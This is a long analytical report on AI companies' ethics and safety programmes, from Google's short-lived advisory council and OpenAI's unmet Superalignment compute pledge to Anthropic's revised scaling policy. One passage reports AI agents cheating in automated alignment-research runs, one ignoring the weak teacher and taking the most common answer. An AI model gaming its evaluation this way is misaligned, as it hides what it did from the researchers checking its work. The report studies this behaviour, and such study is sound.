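The experiment is fairly good evidence that showing developers a document doesn't greatly change their choices. It can't show that ethics programmes fail, because nobody in the imaginary company checked the decisions or could overrule them. Real examples may influence developers more than rules do. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44, though students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

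### From "ethics" to "safety" at OpenAI

Companies' public language has changed since the first wave of ethical principles. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, analysed 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title included the word. In 2024, OpenAI's articles mentioned safety 687 times and ethics 7 times. Its research publications used the language of ethics more often, in 31 of 180, but usually in passing.

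Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a narrower language of safety and alignment, which puts technical and compliance work ahead of questions of justice. The change in language is clear, even though the yearly figures are raw counts. Some of the growth in "safety" must come from OpenAI publishing more, but more publishing would also have increased the use of "ethics".

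They also say they found significant ethics washing, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Ethics washing requires a company to advertise its ethics, and OpenAI hardly mentioned ethics. Word counts also can't show what the company built. Kate avoided the word "ethics" because she wanted her fairness work to succeed, and a company might likewise study bias and call it safety work. To test the claim, researchers would need records of product decisions, or of what OpenAI's safety teams asked for and received.

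### What the best-known bodies could decide

Google's external council is the most famous failure of a corporate ethics programme. Google's head of global affairs announced it on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), as an addition to the company's internal reviews. Its eight members would consider difficult questions about topics such as facial recognition and fairness. VentureBeat's *Google gathers an external panel to consider AI challenges* (2019) reported that they would meet four times that year and that a public summary of their findings would follow. The council could criticise projects but could not stop them or demand changes.

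Google's advisory council never held a meeting. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, mainly because of her statements about transgender people. Another member withdrew. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google said it could not work as intended "in the current environment" and ended it. According to a defence of the council published by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2019), Google had wanted outspoken critics with a wide range of views to "stress test" a policy it had written internally. That is a legitimate use for an advisory body, and critics can't know how much Google would have listened. But staff protest had more influence over Google's decisions than the council did.

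Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. Its members could do research, propose methods and advise product teams, but they could not stop a product, and managers could prevent them from publishing. In late 2020, Gebru co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they pick up from their training text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for doing so and said that if Google refused them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google ended her employment immediately.

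Gebru says that Google fired her, while Google said that it had accepted her resignation. Google also said that she had submitted the paper too late for a proper review and that the paper ignored recent research on reducing energy use and bias. An academic conference accepted the paper a few months later, which suggests that it met normal standards but doesn't settle whether Google's criticisms were fair. In February 2021, Google fired Mitchell, saying that she had broken its security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Press reports said that she had been searching her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru.

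Even by Google's account, managers controlled what its ethics researchers could publish about a technology important to the business. The departures also discouraged people elsewhere. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed mentioned Gebru as an example of the risk that people from marginalised backgrounds take in this work.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI set company-wide rules, while a separate Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply them. Microsoft cut that team from about 30 people to seven in late 2022 and laid off the rest in March 2023, as it hurried to put OpenAI's models into its products. Former members said they had warned that an image generator could harm artists by copying their styles, and that Microsoft began public tests without the safeguards they had proposed. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch in response to their concerns.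 It kept the Office of Responsible AI and said it was employing more people to do such work in its product teams.

Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in 2022. In November 2023, it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group that builds generative AI products. The move could be an improvement, since the people Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted to be involved earlier in product development. But the staff could also lose their independence, because they now report to managers who have products to launch. The outcome probably depends on who judges their work and whether they can take an objection to someone outside the group.

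Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company, but only on individual posts. Meta created the Board in 2020 to hear appeals about posts on its social networks, and funded it through a separate trust. If the Board decides that Meta should restore or remove a post, Meta has to comply unless doing so could break the law. Meta also has to respond to the Board's recommendations on wider policy, but does not have to follow them. The Board cannot order a change to the algorithms that choose what users see, or stop the release of an AI model.

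In 2021, the Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but told the company to replace the open-ended ban with a defined penalty. Facebook set a two-year term. In early 2024, after a case about an edited video of Joe Biden, the Board advised Meta to label misleading altered media more often and delete less of it. Meta soon said it would label AI-generated content much more widely. But the Board's binding decisions covered only individual posts, and Meta kept control of larger choices. When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, it did not need the Board's consent, and the Board could only criticise the change afterwards.

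### Was Google's council a symbolic office?

Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, propose a way for outsiders to recognise a symbolic ethics office. It relies on companies' actions, because outsiders can't observe intentions. An outsider checks whether the office is genuine, whether it has power, what it can monitor and who monitors it. The first two checks determine whether the office is symbolic. The checks on monitoring can reveal other faults, such as too few staff or managers who use the office to hide misconduct.

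Biddle and colleagues take their account of power from organisation theory. An office has power if it meets three conditions, each at least to some degree: it helps the company deal with uncertainty, the company can't easily replace it, and it is central, meaning that other teams' work depends on it and closing it would quickly cause serious disruption. They apply part of this account to Google's council, and there is enough on the public record to apply the rest.

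A genuine ethics office works with the people who build products and turns stated values into specific requirements. Google's AI council met this test only in part. It could work from published principles, and its members came from outside the company, which gave them some independence. MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019) reported that the council would review the company's projects and plans. But it could only make recommendations, which product teams were free to ignore.

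The council does worse on power. It might have helped Google deal with uncertainty by warning it about public reactions, but it closed before it could. It was also easy to replace, and Google wrote in its closing note that it would "find different ways of getting outside opinions". Nor was the council central to Google's work, since it was due to meet four times in a year, no project needed its approval, and its closure had no visible effect on Google's products.

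The council was also poorly placed to monitor Google. Its members were unpaid volunteers, so they had little capacity to investigate a company of that size, and Google could dissolve the council at any time. The planned public report would have given outsiders some information, though. The council was symbolic by these tests, but they assess only its design, because it never had a chance to work.

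It is less clear whether Google was also ethics washing. Biddle and colleagues say that companies often ethics wash by creating an office without power, but that such an office doesn't prove ethics washing. Google advertised the council as a source of "diverse perspectives to inform our work", a modest claim that roughly matches the powers it gave the council. Critics have a stronger case if they say that Google gained a reputation for accountability without becoming more accountable.

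Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises an ethics office takes on a duty to answer reasonable questions about it. If the company refuses or replies with marketing material, outsiders who can't see the facts have some reason to suspect ethics washing, though later evidence could change their minds. Good questions include whether the office has ever refused a project and whether other teams obeyed.

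Biddle and colleagues also consider the objection that their standard is too demanding. An ethics office that only put up posters might still prompt a researcher to think about a harm they would have missed. They accept this but still call such an office performative. That seems too strict, because an office that changes a few decisions by persuasion has had a real effect, even if nobody was required to follow its advice.

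Another problem with the centrality test, which asks whether closing the office would quickly disrupt the company, is that valuable preventive work often fails it. If a factory dismissed its fire inspector, production would continue as normal until there was a fire. Microsoft and Meta closed ethics teams without obvious disruption, which is good evidence that the companies could operate without the teams but weak evidence that the teams had prevented no harm.

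### Products that reviews changed or stopped

Reviews have affected some products. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw features of its Face software that inferred people's emotions, age or gender from photographs. It presented the decision as a result of its Responsible AI Standard and cited, among other reasons, the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are. Existing customers lost access a year later, but Microsoft kept some of the technology for controlled uses such as an app for blind people.

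The heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM described other cases to reporters in 2021. Google's cloud business had turned down a financial firm that wanted to use AI to help decide whom to lend to, because the system might repeat racial and gender biases. Google had also blocked new features for analysing emotions, Microsoft had restricted software that imitated voices, and IBM had refused a client's request for an advanced facial recognition system. Panels of executives or other leaders made these decisions, which fits the view of Ali and colleagues' interviewees that ethics staff need support from people with power over products.

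These cases show that ethics programmes sometimes make a difference. They are weaker evidence that the programmes would restrain a company when it mattered most, because the companies chose which examples to disclose and none of the products was essential to their business. Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team while it was racing its competitors, though it continued to review products in other ways.

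But the public record is also biased against ethics teams. Journalists report a biased product or the dismissal of a well-known researcher. They are unlikely to report that an ethicist persuaded an engineer to replace a dataset in the first month, and confidentiality rules may stop both from discussing it. Google says its own process includes this kind of early work. In a statement to the US Senate, Doshi described policies for guiding development and responding to harms found early in the research and ethics review, and if that process works, the public won't see much of its success.

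The companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many projects their reviewers rejected or changed, and how often a senior manager overruled them. Some details would have to stay confidential, but a company could publish totals without naming clients or unreleased products.

### Where an ethics team's power comes from

If a company can ignore its ethics team without consequences, the team's influence depends on goodwill. Biddle and colleagues describe three kinds of pressure that could change this: demands from customers and the public, government regulation, and threats from people the company needs, such as investors or employees who are hard to replace.

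Employee protests helped end Google's council, so this kind of pressure can work quickly. But stopping something unpopular is easier than overseeing hundreds of products for years. Most of the people interviewed by Ali and colleagues put more hope in regulation. They expected senior managers to take ethics seriously if breaking the rules brought financial penalties, and they thought legal standards could settle some of the fairness questions that staff now have to answer alone. But they worried about crude rules, such as one requiring every platform to collect demographic data on its users.

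Customers have less influence than they could, because they can rarely see how a company tested its product. They also may not want what the critics want. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (March 2026), the Oxford philosopher Harcourt calls his disdain for ethics washing justified but warns against using AI as a scapegoat. He uses "us-washing" to mean condemning AI in a way that hides our own part in creating and wanting it. He remembers a railway station notice that told staff to smile when they gave change. He suggests that a society that had already turned friendliness into an instruction shouldn't be surprised when it builds chatbots that pretend to sympathise.

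Harcourt criticises consumers as well as producers. But they need not share responsibility equally, because a company can test its product for bias and delay the launch, while a customer usually can't find out whether anyone tested it. His argument helps explain why ethics staff struggle to win arguments against a company's metrics. The engagement that James's team had to argue against came from what users chose to watch and click on.

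## What happened to OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power?

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to learning to control AI much smarter than people. Ten months later it broke up the team leading that research, and people who knew the team's work said the team had never received the promised compute. OpenAI replied that it was keeping its promise, which it said covered safety work across the whole company. There is strong evidence that OpenAI underfunded the team, but much less about what happened to the research afterwards.

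### A plan to automate alignment research

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the new team. Their goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) within four years. Most of OpenAI's previous alignment team joined them, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

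The standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Someone who can't follow a million lines of code can't usefully rate it. The team therefore planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human expert and run it on a vast scale to help align more capable systems. The compute mattered so much because more chips would mean more research.

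A misaligned automated researcher could produce work that only looked sound, so much of the plan was about checking. To train the system, the team would use other AI models to help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone. It would also study how training on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't. It would search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

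OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and conceded that it was "not guaranteed to succeed", though it was optimistic. It also set a demanding standard, since a solution would have to come with evidence that convinced machine-learning and safety researchers. OpenAI hoped that even if the team fell short, its findings would help others plan. These caveats were mild for such a long shot, but OpenAI also warned that nobody yet had a way to control a superintelligent AI and that one could arrive within the decade.

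### How much was 20%?

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The base was OpenAI's compute in July 2023, so it would not grow with the company. The wording doesn't settle how much the team would get each year. If OpenAI's chips in July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year, the company could have meant 20 units every year (80 over the four years) or 20 units in total (5 a year).

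*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an article in Fortune, cites a person familiar with the team who said that OpenAI never told the team which interpretation of the pledge was right. The same person raised the possibility that the team would get 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth. On that schedule, OpenAI could have given the team very little for ten months without breaking the pledge.

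The promised amount also became a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grew. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gives the company's computing capacity as 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. If the 2023 figure represents the compute OpenAI had secured when it made the promise, the pledged fifth was 0.04 gigawatts.

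| Year | OpenAI's capacity | Share of capacity if the team got 20% of the 2023 stock every year | Share of capacity if it got 5% of the 2023 stock every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 2.1% | 0.5% |

These figures are rough. "Secured" may include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received, which would make the base larger, but newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, counting better hardware. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 stock would have been 5% of the total in 2024 and little more than 1% in 2025.

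The promise was still expensive when OpenAI made it. By the figures of Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, the company had annualised revenue of roughly $10 billion per gigawatt in all three years, so 0.04 gigawatts corresponds to about $400 million a year. That is only an average, and a lot of compute goes to research that earns nothing directly. But Friar also writes that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. Any manager who gave chips to Superalignment was therefore giving up easily measured growth for research whose value was very hard to measure.

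### Refused requests and two resignations

Kahn spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, and all said it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. The sources said the team's regular budget was far below the promised level and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for more. One said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

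Tech Brew reports that a later New Yorker investigation found the team got only around 1% or 2%, on the oldest hardware. If this is a share of all OpenAI's compute, it equals between 1% and 6% of the 2023 stock, depending on whether we use the company's capacity in 2023 or 2024. OpenAI would then have fallen far short of 20 units a year but might have come close to 5. So whether it broke the promise depends partly on which annual amount it meant, which it never specified.

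Sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting computing power began. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five sources said the shortage got worse after this, and sources also said the team had lost the only member with enough influence to secure its share. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, a public promise depended on one executive's standing, much as ethics staff at other companies depended on personal allies. The other account is worse for OpenAI, because it means the company left the team short of computing power even while Sutskever was influential.

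Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining members of the team, which had numbered about 25, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. In a friendly parting message, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) "that is both safe and beneficial" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). AGI usually means AI about as capable as people across most tasks.

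Leike said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaints were about authority and priorities, and he did not say that the technical problem was impossible.

Leike's statement deserves more weight than Sutskever's because departing staff at the time risked losing valuable shares if they criticised the company, while praise carried no such risk. OpenAI said it had never enforced that condition and would remove it. Leike also made the claim about compute under his own name, which makes Kahn's anonymous sources harder to dismiss.

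Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep improving as models became more powerful. They described an approach based on rigorous testing and tight feedback, which Kahn interprets as focusing much more on models under development than on theories about future ones. That is a defensible research strategy, but it differs from the one OpenAI had announced ten months earlier. Their reply did not explain what had happened to the promised computing power.

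OpenAI addressed its computing pledge that summer, after five US senators wrote to Altman. In *Letter to OpenAI* (Office of Senator Schatz), they asked what steps the company was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research or, if it wasn't doing so, what the real percentage was. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said OpenAI would uphold the promise over multiple years. Kwon also wrote that the promise had always covered safety work throughout the company. Altman repeated this in a post quoted by NDTV, referring to "safety efforts across the entire company".

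The original announcement only partly supports this defence. OpenAI dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence and said that many teams would contribute, so it never promised all the compute to one team. But it also said that the new effort was in addition to its work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI now counts that work towards the 20%, it has made the promise much easier to keep. Altman's post also left out the words "secured to date", so a reader could easily think he meant a fifth of everything OpenAI had in 2024.

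### Can a weak supervisor train a stronger model?

The team did publish some research before it closed. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, December 2023) reported an experiment on one of the plan's central problems, which is how people could supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. Nobody had a superhuman system to test, so the researchers used a small, weak model in place of the human supervisor and a much stronger model in place of the superhuman AI.

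They trained the weak model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, mistakes included. They trained the strong model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find the best it could do. Their measure was the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closed:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

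If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only copied its teacher's answers, including the errors, would recover none of it. Burns and colleagues hoped the student would do better because a strong model may already be able to judge, for example, whether a piece of code follows an instruction. The teacher then only needs to draw out that ability.

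On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. The strongest student typically recovered about 25% of the gap with the weakest teacher, but nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for favoring its own answers over the teacher's. On chess puzzles, students learned well from slightly weaker teachers but hardly at all from the weakest ones.

Students did worst at predicting which of two answers people would prefer, a task taken directly from the training of ChatGPT. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This is probably the most important result, because the task is the closest of the three to real alignment work. Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback alone would probably work poorly on superhuman models. They presented their improvements as proof that progress was possible and did not recommend using them yet.

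The experiment was also easier than the real problem in at least two ways. Models learn a great deal about human behaviour during training, so a future system might imitate a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than these students imitated a small model's. The students had been trained on plenty of human-level work, but a superhuman system would have no superhuman examples to train on.

Later research supports some of the team's ideas. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses the method mathematically and finds that its main limits come from the quality of the weak teacher and the training objective. Too much training makes the student fit the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues had seen this in students with much weaker teachers, which often improved at first and then got worse.

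In April 2026, two of the original researchers, Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, now at Anthropic, combined the experiment with the plan to automate alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model from a weak one. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. After five more days, the agents recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

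The agents' success did not fully carry over to other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics but 47% on coding. A trial on one of Anthropic's own, much larger models produced no clear improvement. The agents also cheated in some runs. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher. The researchers were able to catch and disqualify such entries because the problem had a known answer, which the hardest alignment problems lack.

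By August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) had extended the approach to ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Its agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, though the humans had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The models were small, and public tests already existed for every fault. Still, researchers, some of them at a rival company, have now carried out a limited version of the plan OpenAI announced in 2023, so the plan was clearly not empty.

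### What became of the later teams

OpenAI has closed or merged several other teams since Superalignment, but they had different jobs. The AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI. OpenAI dissolved it in October 2024, when its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage wrote that neither the world nor any frontier company was ready. But he said he was leaving to publish more freely, and he praised OpenAI's growing investment in safety culture. The company divided his colleagues among other teams and moved some of their projects to a new mission alignment team.

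OpenAI also closed its mission alignment team in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. It moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Despite its name, the team did little technical alignment research. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* describes its work as explaining the company's mission to staff and the public, and helping to keep internal operations consistent with it. The closure is therefore weak evidence about technical safety, but any project that had come from AGI Readiness now needed its third team in less than two years.

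The changes in mid-2026 affected technical work more directly. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving as OpenAI put safety and research under a single vice-president. A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause a catastrophe. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes the closure as part of a restructuring. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

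### Did OpenAI starve the work or absorb it?

Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that OpenAI abandoned the work. He reasons that people who fear a catastrophe from AI would hardly leave the leading company unless it had stopped supporting their research. He rejects the possibility that the team had become obsolete and its leaders were trying to stay relevant, since Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to prestigious work on making AI more capable. Even if OpenAI's leaders had come to think the danger was smaller, he says, ten months was far too short to justify closing the team.

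Salib argues convincingly that the research had not become obsolete. His argument about the departures is weaker, because researchers could also do this work outside OpenAI, as Leike later did at Anthropic. Salib also doesn't consider whether the work could have continued in other parts of OpenAI.

OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation. Several safety experts told The Information that separating them from other researchers might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it could create an us-versus-them attitude. The same article warned that the new structure seemed to give Altman more direct power. The researchers could also lose some independence by joining a larger group, as with the breakup of Meta's Responsible AI team.

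Some evidence suggests that safety work continued. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a tool announced in November 2026 for tracking and stopping AI workloads, and in September the company shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. But these efforts mainly concern systems that already exist or are close to release. Superalignment's task was to prepare for systems that people could no longer supervise, and a company can do more safety work on current systems while neglecting that preparation.

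Reorganisation also can't explain why managers refused the team's requests for compute before May 2024, when it was still OpenAI's main group working on the problem. Moving its members afterwards may have been sensible, but the evidence suggests that the team was starved of compute during those ten months. The promise may still have been sincere. Compute was scarce, ChatGPT was growing quickly, and the team had no guaranteed budget to protect its share.

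Compute records would be the best evidence for the period since then. They would need to show how much compute OpenAI used each quarter to align future systems, in units that don't change as the company grows, and to list safety work on current products separately. If the work moved elsewhere in the company, the compute used for it should have held steady or risen after the team closed, and many of the team's former members should have kept working on the same problem. If OpenAI gave the work too little compute, the amount used should have remained low, and most of those people should have left or switched to current products. It would also help to know how often managers refused requests for extra compute from safety researchers compared with everyone else. The number of published papers is weaker evidence because a company may keep good research private for commercial reasons.

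OpenAI could still fulfil the promise on its most lenient reading, because the four years run until July 2027. Doing so would take relatively little compute. OpenAI said in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already secured more than 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States, although much of it may not be running yet. A fifth of the 2023 stock would be about 0.4% of that capacity. But OpenAI originally planned to use the compute over four years to prepare for superintelligence, and a large allocation in the final months would leave little time to act on the results.

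## Do companies keep their safety promises when rivals are close?

Companies tend to keep the safety promises that require little sacrifice. Anthropic's most demanding promise was to stop building stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that less careful rivals would continue even if it stopped. Yet that autumn, with competitors just as close, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model and Anthropic postponed a training run. Both companies have also begun to allow outside testing, though on their own terms.

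### Scoring sixteen companies

In July 2023, the White House announced that seven leading AI companies had made eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers before release, guarding them against theft and researching the risks to society, but nobody set up a way to check whether the companies did these things.

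Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. The commitment to research social risks, for example, became four indicators, including whether a company protects children and whether it advances AI safety research. The researchers gave a company a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. They ignored leaks and press reports, and stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024.

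The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), and Apple came last with 13%. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, and each scored at least 60%.

Companies did worst at showing that they protect their model weights. These are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, averaged a little over 50%. Some of the zeros mean little because those signatories largely don't develop their own models. Meta also scored zero, but it had already published the weights of many of its models for anyone to download.

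The scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish information, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security publicly. A company with excellent security that it kept private would score zero for security. The method can also score a company too highly. A few published papers might earn the point for advancing safety research even if managers were refusing the safety team computing power, as OpenAI's managers reportedly did with its Superalignment team.

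Wang and colleagues also can't tell how much of this work the companies would have done without the promises. They suggest that companies report what they did for each commitment six months after signing, in a form outsiders can verify. None of the 30 indicators covers the hardest case, in which a company holds back a model while a rival is about to release one.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

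Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) did cover that case. The original version (Anthropic, 2023) dealt only with catastrophes that a model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to put stricter safeguards in place before going further.

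Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, highlighted the company's promise to "pause the scaling" of models or delay their deployment. The promise applied whenever the company's ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. As late as May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called the whole policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

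Anthropic's safety promise always had an exception, and Williams and Freund describe how it widened in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, allowed this if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people took the promise to be binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

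Anthropic never paused under the old policy, so nobody knows whether it would have kept its promise to do so. It did keep some less demanding promises. In May 2025, it activated its third level of safeguards, which include software that scans users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard for that level, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risks in question.

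The company has also admitted small failures. In October 2024, it disclosed that one round of tests finished three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. When a company keeps rewriting rules it struggles to meet, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is learning from experience or lowering its standards.

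The timing of the largest rewrite raises the same suspicion. The old policy required Anthropic to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of misalignment if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its new model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, it rewrote the policy, replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation.

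### When Anthropic still has to delay

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept the protections it had already built, but moved most of the stricter safeguards for future models, including security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights, into its recommendations for the industry. It wrote that it could not commit to following these recommendations on its own.

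Anthropic took on some new duties in exchange. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report on its public models and its riskier internal ones, with its reasons for continuing. If those reasons rest largely on the risk that other companies' AI already poses, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that elects most of the board, must approve the report. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

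A promise to delay survives in an appendix, under narrower conditions.

| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
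| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily with a delay |

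The table leaves out the situation that Anthropic considers likely, in which several companies are close together and some are careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, so its written obligation to stop is weakest when its rivals are close.

Both promises to delay also depend on what counts as "highly capable". In February, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set it at either models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or a doubling in the speed of AI progress, with automation as a plausible cause of much of the increase. Anthropic explained that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

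That definition makes sense for catching the start of a runaway acceleration, but Anthropic also uses it to determine when a Risk Report automatically gets an outside review. This happens only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that a safety researcher would need to judge the report. A high bar therefore postpones both the duty to delay and the duty to allow outside review.

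Other changes since February have been mixed. In April, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so. Later that month, it gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. In July, it promised to disclose every redaction in its public reports, but it also narrowed access to the complete versions. It had shared them with all staff who have regular clearance, and must now share them with at least 200 employees. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material.

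Anthropic has met several of its non-binding goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026, nearly three months ahead of schedule, the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The target was for the system to match or beat the outsiders Anthropic pays to do the same work. This is some evidence that a public goal can motivate a company without binding it, though Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result.

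### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic argues that it dropped its promise because of a collective action problem. The total danger from AI depends on every developer. If the most careful one pauses to build safeguards while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The careful company also falls behind and loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The world could then end up less safe than if that company had carried on.

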